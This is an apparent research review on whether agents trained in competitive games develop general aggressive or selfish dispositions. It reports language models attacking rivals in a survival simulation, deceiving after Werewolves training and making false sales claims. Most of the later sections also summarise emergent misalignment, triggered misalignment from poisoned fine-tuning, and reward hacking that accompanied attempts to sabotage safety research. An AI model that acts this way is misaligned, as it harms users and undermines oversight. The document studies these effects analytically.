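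Training partners can also affect whether agents end up in conflict. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Those that trained only with one other learning agent ended up defecting against each other, while those that also trained with a varied pool of simple opponents ended up cooperating. The varied pool gave agents a reason to work out whom they were facing and adjust within a single episode.

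The varied pool led agents to cooperate through mutual extortion, not by making them kinder. An agent that adapts to its partner is open to extortion, meaning that the partner can shape its behaviour and take the larger share. In the experiments, agents learned to extort a partner that adapted in a fixed way. When two extorting agents met, each pushed the other towards cooperation. The payoffs were the same with and without the varied pool, so a prediction from the payoffs alone would have missed the difference.

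### Preferences written into the reward

Some researchers change an agent's reward so that it also depends on what others receive. They borrow social value orientation from psychology, where it describes how a person prefers to divide resources between themselves and others. An angle represents this preference. At 0° only the agent's own reward counts, at 45° its own and others' rewards count equally, and at 90° only others' rewards count. Negative angles represent competitive preferences, which treat others' losses as gains.

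Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used the simpler formula:

$$\hat{r}_i = r_i\cos\theta_i + \bar{r}_{-i}\sin\theta_i.$$

Here $r_i$ is the agent's own reward, $\bar{r}_{-i}$ is the average reward of the other players, and training maximises $\hat{r}_i$. One agent had an angle of −15°, which gives its own reward a weight of about 0.97 and the others' average a weight of about −0.26. For this agent, giving up a quarter of a point of its own reward raises $\hat{r}_i$ if doing so lowers the others' average by a whole point.

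In one of the games, five players eat mushrooms. A red mushroom gives 1 point to whoever eats it. A player that eats an orange one loses 0.1 points and is frozen for 15 steps, and each red mushroom then has a one in four chance of being destroyed. Each destroyed red mushroom that another player would have eaten is worth about 0.065 to the −15° agent, so destroying two makes up for the 0.1-point penalty. Agents with low or negative angles mainly ate red mushrooms but also ate some orange ones, behavior the researchers call "spiteful".

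It seems fair to call this choice spite, since the eater destroys food at a loss to itself. But the designers' reward formula also encourages it. Here a rival's loss raises the agent's reward directly, whereas in Gathering it affects training only through the apples left for the agent.

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier treated the angle as a target:

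$$U_i = r_i - w\left|\theta_i^{\text{SVO}} - \theta(\vec{R})\right|, \qquad \theta(\vec{R}) = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar{r}_{-i}}{r_i}\right).$$

If an agent earns 4 points while the others average 2, the actual angle $\theta(\vec{R})$ is about 27°. An agent with a target of 45° is then penalised for the 18° gap, and the weight $w$ sets the size of the penalty. With a target of 0°, the simpler formula gives the agent no reason to care what others earn, but the target formula, as written, penalises it whenever they earn anything, because the angle is 0° only when the agent alone has a reward.

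McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, five at a time, on Clean Up and on HarvestPatch, an apple game in which a patch never regrows once players eat its last apple. In both games, players could also fine each other, losing the same small amount of reward themselves as in Harvest. Populations with a selfish target of 0° fined each other often at first, which pushed everyone's score below zero, and then learned to stop. A selfish reward therefore led to fewer attacks in these games, where attacking immediately reduced the attacker's own reward, and to more attacks in Gathering, where it did not.

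The table gives the average total reward of the group and its equality, where 1 means that everyone earned the same:

| Population | HarvestPatch reward | Equality | Clean Up reward | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The fully altruistic populations produced a lot but shared it very unequally. Every agent preferred that others collect the reward, but some still had to collect it. All of them had trained with the same 90° formula, yet most behaved like altruists and worked for the group, while a few specialised in collecting apples and took most of them.

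This helps answer whether a preference written into the reward becomes the agent's own disposition. Once the weights are fixed, the reward formula has no further effect. The label "90° agent" then describes how the agent trained, and for the agents that took most of the apples, it would be a poor guide to what they do next.

McKee and colleagues also studied how agents behaved after training, using one mixed population in each game and 100 episodes with randomly chosen groups of five. Agents with higher targets were more likely to spare the last apple in a patch and kept further away from others. In Clean Up, they removed more pollution and set off for the river while apples were still in view. The agents generally acted somewhat more selfishly than their targets implied, but the differences between them lasted from group to group.

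In these cases the preference did leave a lasting tendency in the policy. The tendency's origin doesn't rule out calling it a disposition, as with the dog that learned to snap over its food. One formula produced considerate behaviour in both HarvestPatch and Clean Up, but the agents in the two games were separate populations, so it is unknown whether an agent that is considerate in one game would be considerate in the other.

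It is similarly unclear what the spiteful mushroom-eaters learned. An agent at −15° may have learned to make others worse off, or only to eat orange mushrooms. If the rules changed so that orange mushrooms fed the other players, an agent that had learned to make others worse off should avoid them, while one that had only learned to eat them should carry on.

Madhushani and colleagues also trained purely selfish agents against partners with a range of social value orientations, then tested them with unfamiliar Melting Pot bots. In Stag Hunt, the agents tended to cooperate with bots that cooperated and defect against those that defected. In Chicken, they tended to exploit cooperative bots and give way to defectors. In the prisoner's dilemma, they defected against everyone.

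In Chicken, the agent gives way to tough partners and takes advantage of gentle ones because that is the best response in each case. Defecting against a cooperator in this version of the game earns 5 points instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0. An observer who saw only these games might call the agent a bully, but the same learning method and the same self-interest produced reciprocity in Stag Hunt. This supports the artifact view for the differences between the games, and also shows that a policy can have a stable pattern of response that carries over to new partners.

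### Changed games

No study has measured whether one trained policy is aggressive across several unrelated games. One practical obstacle is that a policy trained in one game may not run in another, because the images it receives and the actions it can choose may differ, as *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* points out. For example, a network with eight outputs for Gathering's eight actions has no outputs for the other two actions in a game with ten.

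Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *OpenSocialJax* that existing collections of social dilemmas do not test how agents adapt when a dilemma's hidden rules change, and that broader collections of games do not cover how such changes affect the dilemma. Their benchmark varies the rules of Clean Up and the commons game across tens of millions of configurations, but the players they tested are language models.

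Research on single agents gives some reason to think that learned aggression could carry over to new settings. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) showed that an agent can keep its abilities in a new setting while pursuing something other than the reward it trained on. For instance, it might still avoid obstacles skilfully but head for the wrong place. This can happen when a feature of the training environment reliably accompanies the reward and the policy comes to depend on that feature.

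The closest example to tagging is an agent described in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which needed keys to open boxes and learned in training to collect them. In the test, it still competently collected many keys, although most were no longer useful for opening boxes. Collecting keys had been a means to reward, as tagging is a means of getting apples, so tagging could in principle persist in the same way.

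*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* distinguishes goal misgeneralization from capability misgeneralization, in which the policy simply acts incompetently in a new setting. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds the condition that the system must still be able to achieve the intended goal there. An agent that fired at empty squares in a world full of apples would not show a misdirected goal. A much better candidate would be an agent that tracked down its rival, hit it twice and then ignored the apples around it, even though it could still pick them.

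The key-collecting agent had no rivals, and valuing keys is not hostile. The research shows that current rewards don't always explain what a trained policy pursues. Whether training in competitive games leads agents to attack even when attacking doesn't earn reward is a separate empirical question.

The closest thing to a test across games comes from XLand, a simulated 3D world that DeepMind described in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). Agents have the same body and actions in every XLand game, so researchers can test the same agent in different games. Only the terrain, objects, other players and goals change. Each agent receives its goal as an input, such as holding a purple sphere or seeing the other player. The researchers trained agents on a huge, constantly changing range of these games, then tested them on games kept out of training.

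Some test games gave players a gadget for tagging each other. In one of them, each player's goal was to keep the other from touching any floor, and the agents managed to score. They could also hold a hilltop by pushing away a rival that came near. Both results show that the agents could act against a rival in an unfamiliar game when the goal required it, but not that they had a general tendency toward aggression, which would appear even without such a goal.

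One experiment came close to testing this. An agent could score by placing either of two spheres on an orange floor, while the other player needed one of those spheres for a different floor. The spheres were equally far away, so the only reason to prefer the uncontested one was to avoid conflict. The researchers compared 13 versions of the agent, saved at regular intervals during the last stage of training. Later versions avoided the contested sphere more and more often, although on average this did not necessarily raise their scores.

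By then, training had shifted towards more competitive games and stronger opponents. If competitive training automatically produced a general tendency to act against rivals, we would expect later versions of the agent to choose the contested sphere at least as often as earlier ones. The experiment is evidence against that idea, but it used a single small world. The agent may also have learned something narrower than conflict avoidance, such as leaving alone any object that another player approaches.

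The researchers also built a version of Chicken in which a player could collaborate or try to "dominate" the other. Agents dominated very early versions of themselves more often, but collaborated increasingly with exact copies of themselves as training went on. The researchers suggest that collaboration needs two capable players, so it may be harder with a weak partner.

"Dominate" is a strong word for an action that takes nothing from a cooperative partner. In the published payoffs, a cooperative player gets 1 whether the other player collaborates or dominates, so the game fails the condition $R > S$ that Leibo and colleagues required of a social dilemma. A dominating player gets 2 against a cooperator, but this means that it has two ways of satisfying its goal where a cooperator has one, not that it earns extra points.

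In 500 simple XLand tasks, agents that received a new goal partway through an episode did almost as well as agents whose internal memory the researchers had reset at the switch. This suggests that pursuing the first goal did not interfere much with pursuing the second. However, the other player stood still throughout these tasks, so there was no earlier conflict that could affect how the agents behaved after the switch.

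## Whether language models carry competitive behaviour beyond the game

A network trained on one grid-world game often cannot run in another. A language model takes in and produces text, so the same weights can play the prisoner's dilemma, write an advertisement and answer a medical question. Researchers can therefore train a model in one setting and test it in a completely different one.

Learned behaviour is also more likely to transfer in a language model than in the agents in Gathering, which started with no knowledge of the world. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. People write about rivals, betrayal and sharing in card games, business and war, so the model probably represents these situations in overlapping ways. Training that changes how it treats an opponent in one game may change representations that it also uses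 elsewhere. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) hoped for this effect in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*. They suggested that if a model understands the words that describe a game, training on that game might teach it a more general principle.

Pretraining also makes the results harder to interpret. The training text describes many fights, so a language model may attack a rival in a game that nobody trained it to play.

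### Models with no training in the test world

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language models in a grid world modelled on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation of agents competing for food. Each agent dies when it runs out of energy. Moving uses 2 units and staying still uses 1. An agent can give energy to a neighbour, or kill the neighbour and take its energy. The prompt contains these rules but no goal. There is no score, and the models' weights stay fixed.

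In the harshest version, two agents start side by side with 20 units each on a grid with no food. An agent that stays still lasts about 20 steps. One that kills the other at the start lasts roughly twice as long but still starves. Each agent sees only the squares around it, so it cannot know that the whole grid is empty.

Masumori and Ikegami ran these trials with their standard prompt and with one extra sentence: "You are a player in a simulation game." GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials with the standard prompt and 16.7 per cent with the extra sentence. These percentages come from very few trials. Masumori and Ikegami do not state the number, but all their percentages are multiples of one sixth, and the standard deviations they give for sharing fit six trials per condition. On that basis, the counts out of six were:

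| Model | Attacked, standard prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Shared, standard prompt | Shared, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

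Given the same situation and prompt, GPT-4o usually attacked and five of the eight models never did, which is evidence that the choice of model affects aggression. If GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were equally likely to attack, a gap as large as five attacks to zero would occur by chance only about 1.5 per cent of the time. There is weaker evidence that framing affects aggression, from differences between the two prompts when the weights and energy levels stayed the same. If the prompt made no difference to GPT-4o, a gap as large as the one between its two results would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked equally often with both prompts.

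Masumori and Ikegami also ran a longer simulation with food and up to 60 agents, in which GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash again attacked while some other models did not. This resembles the consistency across situations that biologists look for in animals, although the two simulations shared most of their rules and wording.

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some models have a genuine survival instinct learned from human writing. They think GPT-4o attacked less under the "game" prompt because it no longer treated the threat as real. But the standard prompt also reads like the start of a survival story, with mentions of death and killing and an instruction for the agent to describe its "thoughts and feelings". GPT-4o may have continued that story in a familiar way, and the word "game" may have led it to write a different kind of story.

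The simplest artifact view does not easily explain these results, because this world had no rewards. The prompt gave the models a way to attack, but no reward explains why GPT-4o attacked and GPT-4.1 did not. That difference must come from how their developers trained them.

Framing can have a large effect on language models even when they have no physical means of attack. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had four leading models of the time debate various topics. In the competitive version, the prompt described a zero-sum contest with one winner, in which the loser would be removed from the platform. Another model rated the contributions for boasting, inflammatory language, flattery and personal attacks. The combined score for persuasive essays rose from 0.27 in an ordinary debate to 1.18 in the competitive one, but for questions with a definite answer it rose only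 from 0.07 to 0.19. Adding a judge that commented on the quality of the proposals reduced the competitive score for essays to 0.71.

The models' weights stayed the same throughout, so training cannot explain the rise. The experiment is partly a test of how the models follow instructions, because the prompt told them they could win only if an evaluator adopted their proposal, though it did not tell them to belittle anyone.

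Other comparisons suggest that selfish play is now common without any special training. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, and its title states the main result. The bidding agents in *Evolving Deception* (2026) usually deceived even when their instructions did not mention deception. If most models defect in a single prisoner's dilemma, defecting there reveals little about any one of them. To show that training in a game made a model more competitive, researchers therefore have to compare it with the same model before training.

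### Training a model to play selfishly

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, researchers trained several open models on three two-player games and rewarded each player for its own points. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the prompt called the actions A and B, every model started fairly cooperative and drifted towards defection.

In Trust-and-Split, another of the games, two players divide ten coins. Each holds a private rock, paper or scissors card. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning card and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. If both ask for all ten, they get five each. Over many rounds, both players do best if the one with the winning card always takes everything. Selfishly trained models revealed their cards honestly, but then both demanded all the coins. They averaged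 27.5 points per round, compared with 49.9 for models trained to maximise the two players' total.

The researchers also trained a model against a fixed opponent, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, so that it could say it valued the coins more, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. Against a different fixed opponent, which answered greed with greed and cooperation with cooperation, selfish training produced a cooperative model. The same kind of reward therefore led to honest greed, lying or cooperation, depending on the partner. This fits the artifact view well, because each model learned what earned reward against its partner. These tests all used the games in which the models had trained, so it remains unknown whether the behaviour transfers to other settings.

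Tennant and colleagues tested transfer to other games. They used Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, and trained it on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The prompt showed a table of payoffs and both players' previous moves, then asked which action would earn the most points. It did not name the game, and it called cooperation "action1" and defection "action2". The main opponent played tit-for-tat, which means copying the other player's last move. Tennant and colleagues trained separate copies of the model with different rewards, including:

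- a selfish reward, equal to the model's own points;
- a duty-based reward, which subtracted 3 points for defecting against an opponent that had just cooperated;
- a utilitarian reward, equal to both players' points added together.

The selfish model learned to defect almost every time. This earned it 1 point per round against tit-for-tat, when steady cooperation would have earned 3. The reward for each answer was the payoff from that round alone, which is always higher for defecting, so even the selfish model did not learn to maximise its own long-term payoff.

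Tennant and colleagues then froze the weights and tested the models on the prisoner's dilemma and four other games, against an opponent that moved at random. They renamed the actions "action3" and "action4" to check that the models had not just memorised the old names. The table gives the model's payoff for each pair of moves, with its own move first (C for cooperate, D for defect). The last two columns give its average payoffs against an opponent that picks each action half the time.

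| Game | C, C | C, D | D, C | D, D | Average from C | Average from D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Chicken | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Defective Coordination | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |

The selfish model behaved much the same way in all five games and cooperated less than the models with purely moral rewards. This could reflect a selfish tendency that carried over, but a model with no special tendency to defect could have made the same choices by reading the payoff table. The prompt asked for the highest score, and against a random opponent, defecting scores at least as well as cooperating in every game except Bach or Stravinsky. In that game, the players only need to choose the same action, so "defect" is a label for the second option and does not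 mean betraying anyone. A model that keeps choosing it there lowers its own score.

The utilitarian model has a similar problem. It cooperated almost every time, even in Defective Coordination, where mutual defection earns the pair 8 points and mutual cooperation earns only 2. It had apparently learned to pick the cooperative option rather than to maximise the total. The duty-based model did better by its own standard in the new games, where it almost never defected against an opponent that had just cooperated.

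Further tests showed how narrow the learning was. When Tennant and colleagues kept the original action names but swapped their meanings, the selfish model kept choosing "action2", which now meant cooperation, so it appeared highly moral while the more prosocial models appeared worse. In another test with the new names, the researchers reversed both the rows and the columns of the payoff table, and the selfish model chose "cooperate" as often as it had previously chosen "defect". It seems to have learned the selfish option's usual position in the table.

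The learned pattern also appeared in prompts with no payoffs. One mentioned only a game, an opponent, the two actions and the opponent's last move. The selfish model chose "action4" after an opponent's "action3" more often than chance. Tennant and colleagues suggest that selfish motivation learned in one scenario can lead to selfish behaviour elsewhere, but they acknowledge that the models may simply have matched the order of the new action names to the order of the old ones. Choosing "action4" also harmed nobody in this prompt, because it had no consequences.

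In their most natural test, the models chose between cleaning a shared flat and waiting for a flatmate to do it. The choices were closer to random, although the selfish model still leaned towards waiting. This is better evidence of selfishness, because leaving the work to someone else is recognisably selfish. But waiting was again labelled "action4", so the order of the names could also explain this preference.

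*MoralReason* (2025) criticises the experiment on similar grounds, arguing that the training and test scenarios are too alike to establish generalisation. The results still show that a habit from one game can appear in prompts where it has no purpose. The habit is a context-bound tendency, in the sense used earlier for dispositions, but its context is surprisingly wide and includes almost anything laid out like the training prompt.

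Further training could largely undo the habit. In another experiment, Tennant and colleagues switched from the selfish reward to a moral one halfway through training. In the later tests, these models played much like those trained only on the moral reward.

### From games to unrelated tasks

*Pedagogical Games*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports transfer between much less similar tasks. The researchers used moral rewards to train language models on games that consisted only of numbers, with no moral language. When they then tested the models in interactive environments whose content was unrelated to the games, harmful actions fell by up to 35 per cent.

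This happened only after training on repeated public goods games. In these games, each member of a group chooses how much to pay into a common pot, which grows and is then shared equally. The group does best if everyone pays, but each member does better by paying less. The games also had to be neither too simple nor too complex for the model. Training on pairwise games of reciprocity did not produce the effect. Tennant and colleagues used a pairwise game, the prisoner's dilemma, so this result gives another reason to doubt that their models learned anything very general.

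*Pedagogical Games* shows that cooperation learned in numerical games can carry over to unrelated settings. This makes transfer of aggression more plausible, though the paper does not demonstrate it. Aggression may transfer less easily, because developers already train their models to be helpful and to avoid harm. Moral rewards in a game support that training, while rewards for beating others may work against it.

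A model can also carry over strategic skill without becoming more hostile. *Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025) describes a seven-billion-parameter model that trained on economics problems and then played unfamiliar games against itself. After the training, it more often reached a Nash equilibrium, where each player's choice is a best response to the others'. It had become better at working out best responses, but someone who tested it only on a single prisoner's dilemma, where the best response is to defect, might think economics had made it greedy.

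He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained models to win competitive party games with hidden roles, then tested them outside games. In Werewolves, for example, two werewolves secretly kill a villager each night, and each day the surviving players talk and vote to execute someone. The villagers have to find the werewolves, who try to mislead them.

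Qwen3 models first learned to imitate the moves of stronger models in games those models had won. They then underwent reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended on whether the model's side won, apart from a penalty for malformed moves. The main model had four billion parameters and played against Google's larger Gemma-3-27B.

For the test outside games, He and colleagues used AI-LieDar, a set of conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news. A salesperson, for instance, might know that a product has a faulty zip. The table shows the percentage of games won and the percentage of AI-LieDar conversations with each kind of answer:

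| | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 reinforcement updates | After 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins in the three training games | 33 | 57 | 81 | 86 |
| Wins in three new hidden-role games | 39 | 40 | 54 | 45 |
| AI-LieDar: outright falsehood | 62 | 47 | 40 | 31 |
| AI-LieDar: concealment or evasion | 22 | 27 | 39 | 45 |
| AI-LieDar: truthful answer | 16 | 26 | 21 | 24 |

Reinforcement learning made the model better at new games of the same type, but further training undid much of this gain. Across a wider set of 17 games, its improvement came mainly from games with hidden roles. It did not improve significantly at simple matrix games.

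Its skill at deception was even narrower. When the model played the hidden side, its win rate against Gemma rose from 52 to 74 per cent over the first 180 updates, but against a model it had never played, it won 37.5 per cent of games both before and after. Its gains in finding hidden players did carry over to the new opponent. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable difference. Reinforcement learning was particularly good at teaching models to read other players, while gains in influencing them depended more on rewards for specific behaviour.

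The AI-LieDar results suggest that a style of deception carried over from the games. During reinforcement learning, the share of hidden players' speeches that accused someone they knew to be innocent rose from 22 to 40 per cent. Hidden players also made fewer statements they knew to be false, perhaps because other players could check those against the record. Outside the games, the model told fewer outright lies and more often concealed or evaded the truth. The share of truthful answers did not change significantly during reinforcement learning and ended higher than in the untrained model.

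Learning to win by deception therefore changed how the model deceived in these conversations, but did not make it deceive more often. The change may still be a problem, since an evasive answer can be harder to catch than a false one. But it is not evidence of aggression, because the model was talking to a customer or user rather than a rival.

### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to compete for customers, voters and readers. A model wrote two sales pitches for the same product, and 20 simulated customers chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to produce pitches like the winning one. They did the same with campaign statements and social media posts. One training method used only the winning messages, while the other, "text feedback", also taught the model to predict what the audience thought of the messages.

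The trained models usually became more persuasive and less honest. The table shows the results of text feedback for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. A win rate above 50 per cent is a gain, because an untrained model would win half of its contests against an identical copy. The harm figures are the percentages of messages that another language model judged to contain a misrepresentation (for sales) or disinformation (for the other tasks).

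| Task and model | Wins against the untrained version | Harm before training | Harm after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou's headline figures sound more dramatic. For instance, the 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation on social media is an increase from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of Qwen's posts. Some of the figures also pair results from different experiments. A 6.3 per cent gain in sales appears with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but Llama achieved the gain with one training method and showed the rise with the other. The "gain in sales" is the model's margin above 50 per cent in head-to-head contests, not additional products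 sold.

The general pattern is still worrying because the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model said a watch case was made of silicone, a detail missing from its product description. The main exception was Llama on social media, where training made its posts more popular and reduced disinformation.

El and Zou measured these harms on the same task each model was trained for. The test products, candidates and news stories were new, but a model trained on sales pitches still wrote sales pitches. The results show that dishonest competition can extend to new examples of the same task, but they are not evidence that a model trained to sell would also lie in an election or treat a rival badly in a game.

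The artifact view explains most of this fairly well. The simulated customers rewarded appealing claims and could not check them, so training reinforced them, including some false ones. The victims were again the audience. Some campaign statements attacked political opponents, and populist rhetoric rose in both models, but the training rewarded votes rather than damage to opponents.

### Broad and triggered transfer

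The strongest evidence that narrow training can change a language model's wider behaviour comes from outside games. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original experiments on "emergent misalignment", in which researchers trained models to write insecure computer code without warning the user. When asked questions unrelated to code, the models then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports broad effects from training on bad advice in a single field, such as car maintenance.

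One explanation is that a model learned many kinds of character, or "personas", from human writing. Training it to give harmful answers on one topic strengthens a malicious character, which then affects its answers on other topics. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reviews evidence for this, including experiments where researchers increased misbehaviour on many tasks by strengthening particular patterns inside a model. It also describes models that learned to cheat on their tasks (reward hacking) during reinforcement learning and, at about the same point in training, began trying to sabotage safety research.

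If competitive training worked like this, it could produce a general tendency to act against rivals. But insecure code harms the person who asked for help, and reward hacking defeats the purpose of the task, whereas a player who defects in the prisoner's dilemma or lies in Werewolves is following the rules. If the persona explanation is right, the effect should depend on the kind of character the winning moves suggest, and a good Werewolves player need not be a malicious person.

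However, a model may become more broadly misaligned even if it regards its behaviour as acceptable. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers first trained a model on documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model expressed this view when questioned and approved of its own hacking, but it still became significantly more misaligned after reinforcement learning that rewarded hacking. A developer who tells a model that ruthless play is fine within a game therefore can't assume that the model will be ruthless only within the game.

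Transfer can also depend on cues in the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 per cent were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of general questions. When the researchers changed "How do I make a quick buck?" to ask about making money in the maritime industry, 4.3 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned. When they changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent were. The misalignment extended well beyond recipes, but appeared only when the subject resembled the harmful part of the training data.

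The effect was larger with insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, with insecure code making up 20 per cent of the examples. The model almost never gave misaligned answers to general questions, but 22.3 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked for them in a coding template. In another experiment, they trained models on insecure code first and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The models could pass the standard tests, but prompts that resembled code still led to misaligned answers.

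A model trained to beat opponents might behave well in ordinary conversation but become hostile when a prompt mentions a score, an opponent or the threat of elimination. This kind of triggered transfer would lie between a habit that stays in one game and a general tendency to attack rivals. None of the game experiments has shown it. But the models that Tennant and colleagues trained became more likely to answer with one of the action names when a prompt mentioned a "game", even though the prompt gave them nothing to win.

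## Tests that would tell a general disposition from a narrow policy

When an agent shoots a rival and then collects more apples, a narrow habit, a general tendency and a motive explain the behaviour equally well. Researchers can separate these explanations only by changing the game so that each one predicts different behaviour.

The simplest version of the artifact view predicts that agents attack when attacking increases their reward under the current rules. But a policy with fixed weights can't adjust to a rule it can't observe, so a supporter of the view would add that agents may keep attacking in scenes that resemble the training environment, even when attacking no longer increases their reward. The table uses this fuller version.

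| Change to the game | Artifact view | General tendency | Motive to outdo or harm rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging still works but gains no apples | Attacks stop, or continue as a habit in familiar scenes | Attacks stay more frequent than in a comparison policy | Attacks continue, because the rival still loses |
| Apples become worthless to the agent | Attacks stop, or continue as a habit | Attacks may continue | Attacks continue |
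| The beam no longer affects the rival | Attacks stop, or continue as a habit | Attacks may continue | Attacks stop once the agent can detect the change |
| Another means of harm replaces the beam | No attacks until the agent learns that they pay | The agent uses the new means more than a comparison policy does | The agent uses the new means once it recognises the effect |
| The game looks different and has different rules | Attacks occur only where they pay or where something looks familiar | Attacks persist | Attacks persist wherever the agent recognises a rival |
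| Each attack costs the agent reward | Attacks stop when the cost exceeds the gain in apples | Attacks fall, but less than in a comparison policy | The agent pays more than it gets back |

Because tendencies come in degrees, several predictions for a general tendency compare the policy being tested with a second policy. The second policy should have the same kind of network and the same amount of training, but it should be trained in an environment that gives it no reason to attack.

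### Attacks that gain nothing

The most direct test is to keep the beam working but remove the benefit of firing it, for example by supplying more apples than two players can pick. Leibo and colleagues ran matches in such worlds but did not report how often the agents fired.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind with keys instead of weapons. A language model, GPT-OSS-20B, had to reach a goal square in a grid. It picked up the key in every run when a locked door blocked the way, but in 17 per cent of runs when the researchers removed the door and left the key. Most of the key-collecting therefore depended on the key being useful, as the artifact view would predict.

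The remaining 17 per cent needs another explanation. In the grid without a door, 75 per cent of the model's wrong moves were towards the key. In another grid, with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. A motive to own keys would explain this, but so would a learned association, since keys in games are usually worth having. The same two kinds of explanation would be possible if an agent kept tagging its rival at a low rate in a world full of apples.

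### Worthless apples and the problem of habit

Research on animal learning offers a way to test what an action is for. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. They then made some rats averse to the food they had worked for and others averse to the other kind. In the final test, pressing the lever delivered nothing, so the rats could not learn anything new about its results. Rats averse to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

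This procedure is called outcome devaluation. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, explain that the aversion came from pairing sucrose pellets with an injection that made the rats ill. Pressing the lever never made them ill, so if the rats pressed it less, it was because they connected it with a food they no longer wanted.

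If a rat keeps pressing a lever after the reward has been devalued, the pressing is a habit. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* reports that animals adjust to devaluation after moderate training but not after very long training. This effect of long training is harder to produce in people. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, cite five failed attempts to create habits in healthy people by overtraining.

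The equivalent step in Gathering would be to make apples worthless to the agent. Once the agent's weights are fixed, rewards no longer affect it, so it would keep picking apples and firing as before. This persistence would show a habit, but it wouldn't be evidence of a drive to remove rivals.

A fair test has to let the agent learn that apples are worthless without learning anything new about the beam. Researchers could put the agent alone in the orchard, resume training with each apple worth nothing, then freeze the weights and bring back the rival. They would also have to clear the agent's stored experience, or it would keep learning from apples that earned a point. An agent that kept a separate value for every situation would pick fewer apples but fire as before, because it had not revisited any situation with a rival in it. The result would be harder to interpret for a neural network,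 because retraining it on apples may unintentionally change its response to rivals.

Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. After the researchers paired the sugar water with illness, the rats cut back on the second action, but they cut back on the first only if they had tasted the sugar water again. Tagging is also an early step in a sequence that ends with an apple, so an agent might stop picking apples and still tag its rival without any motive to harm it.

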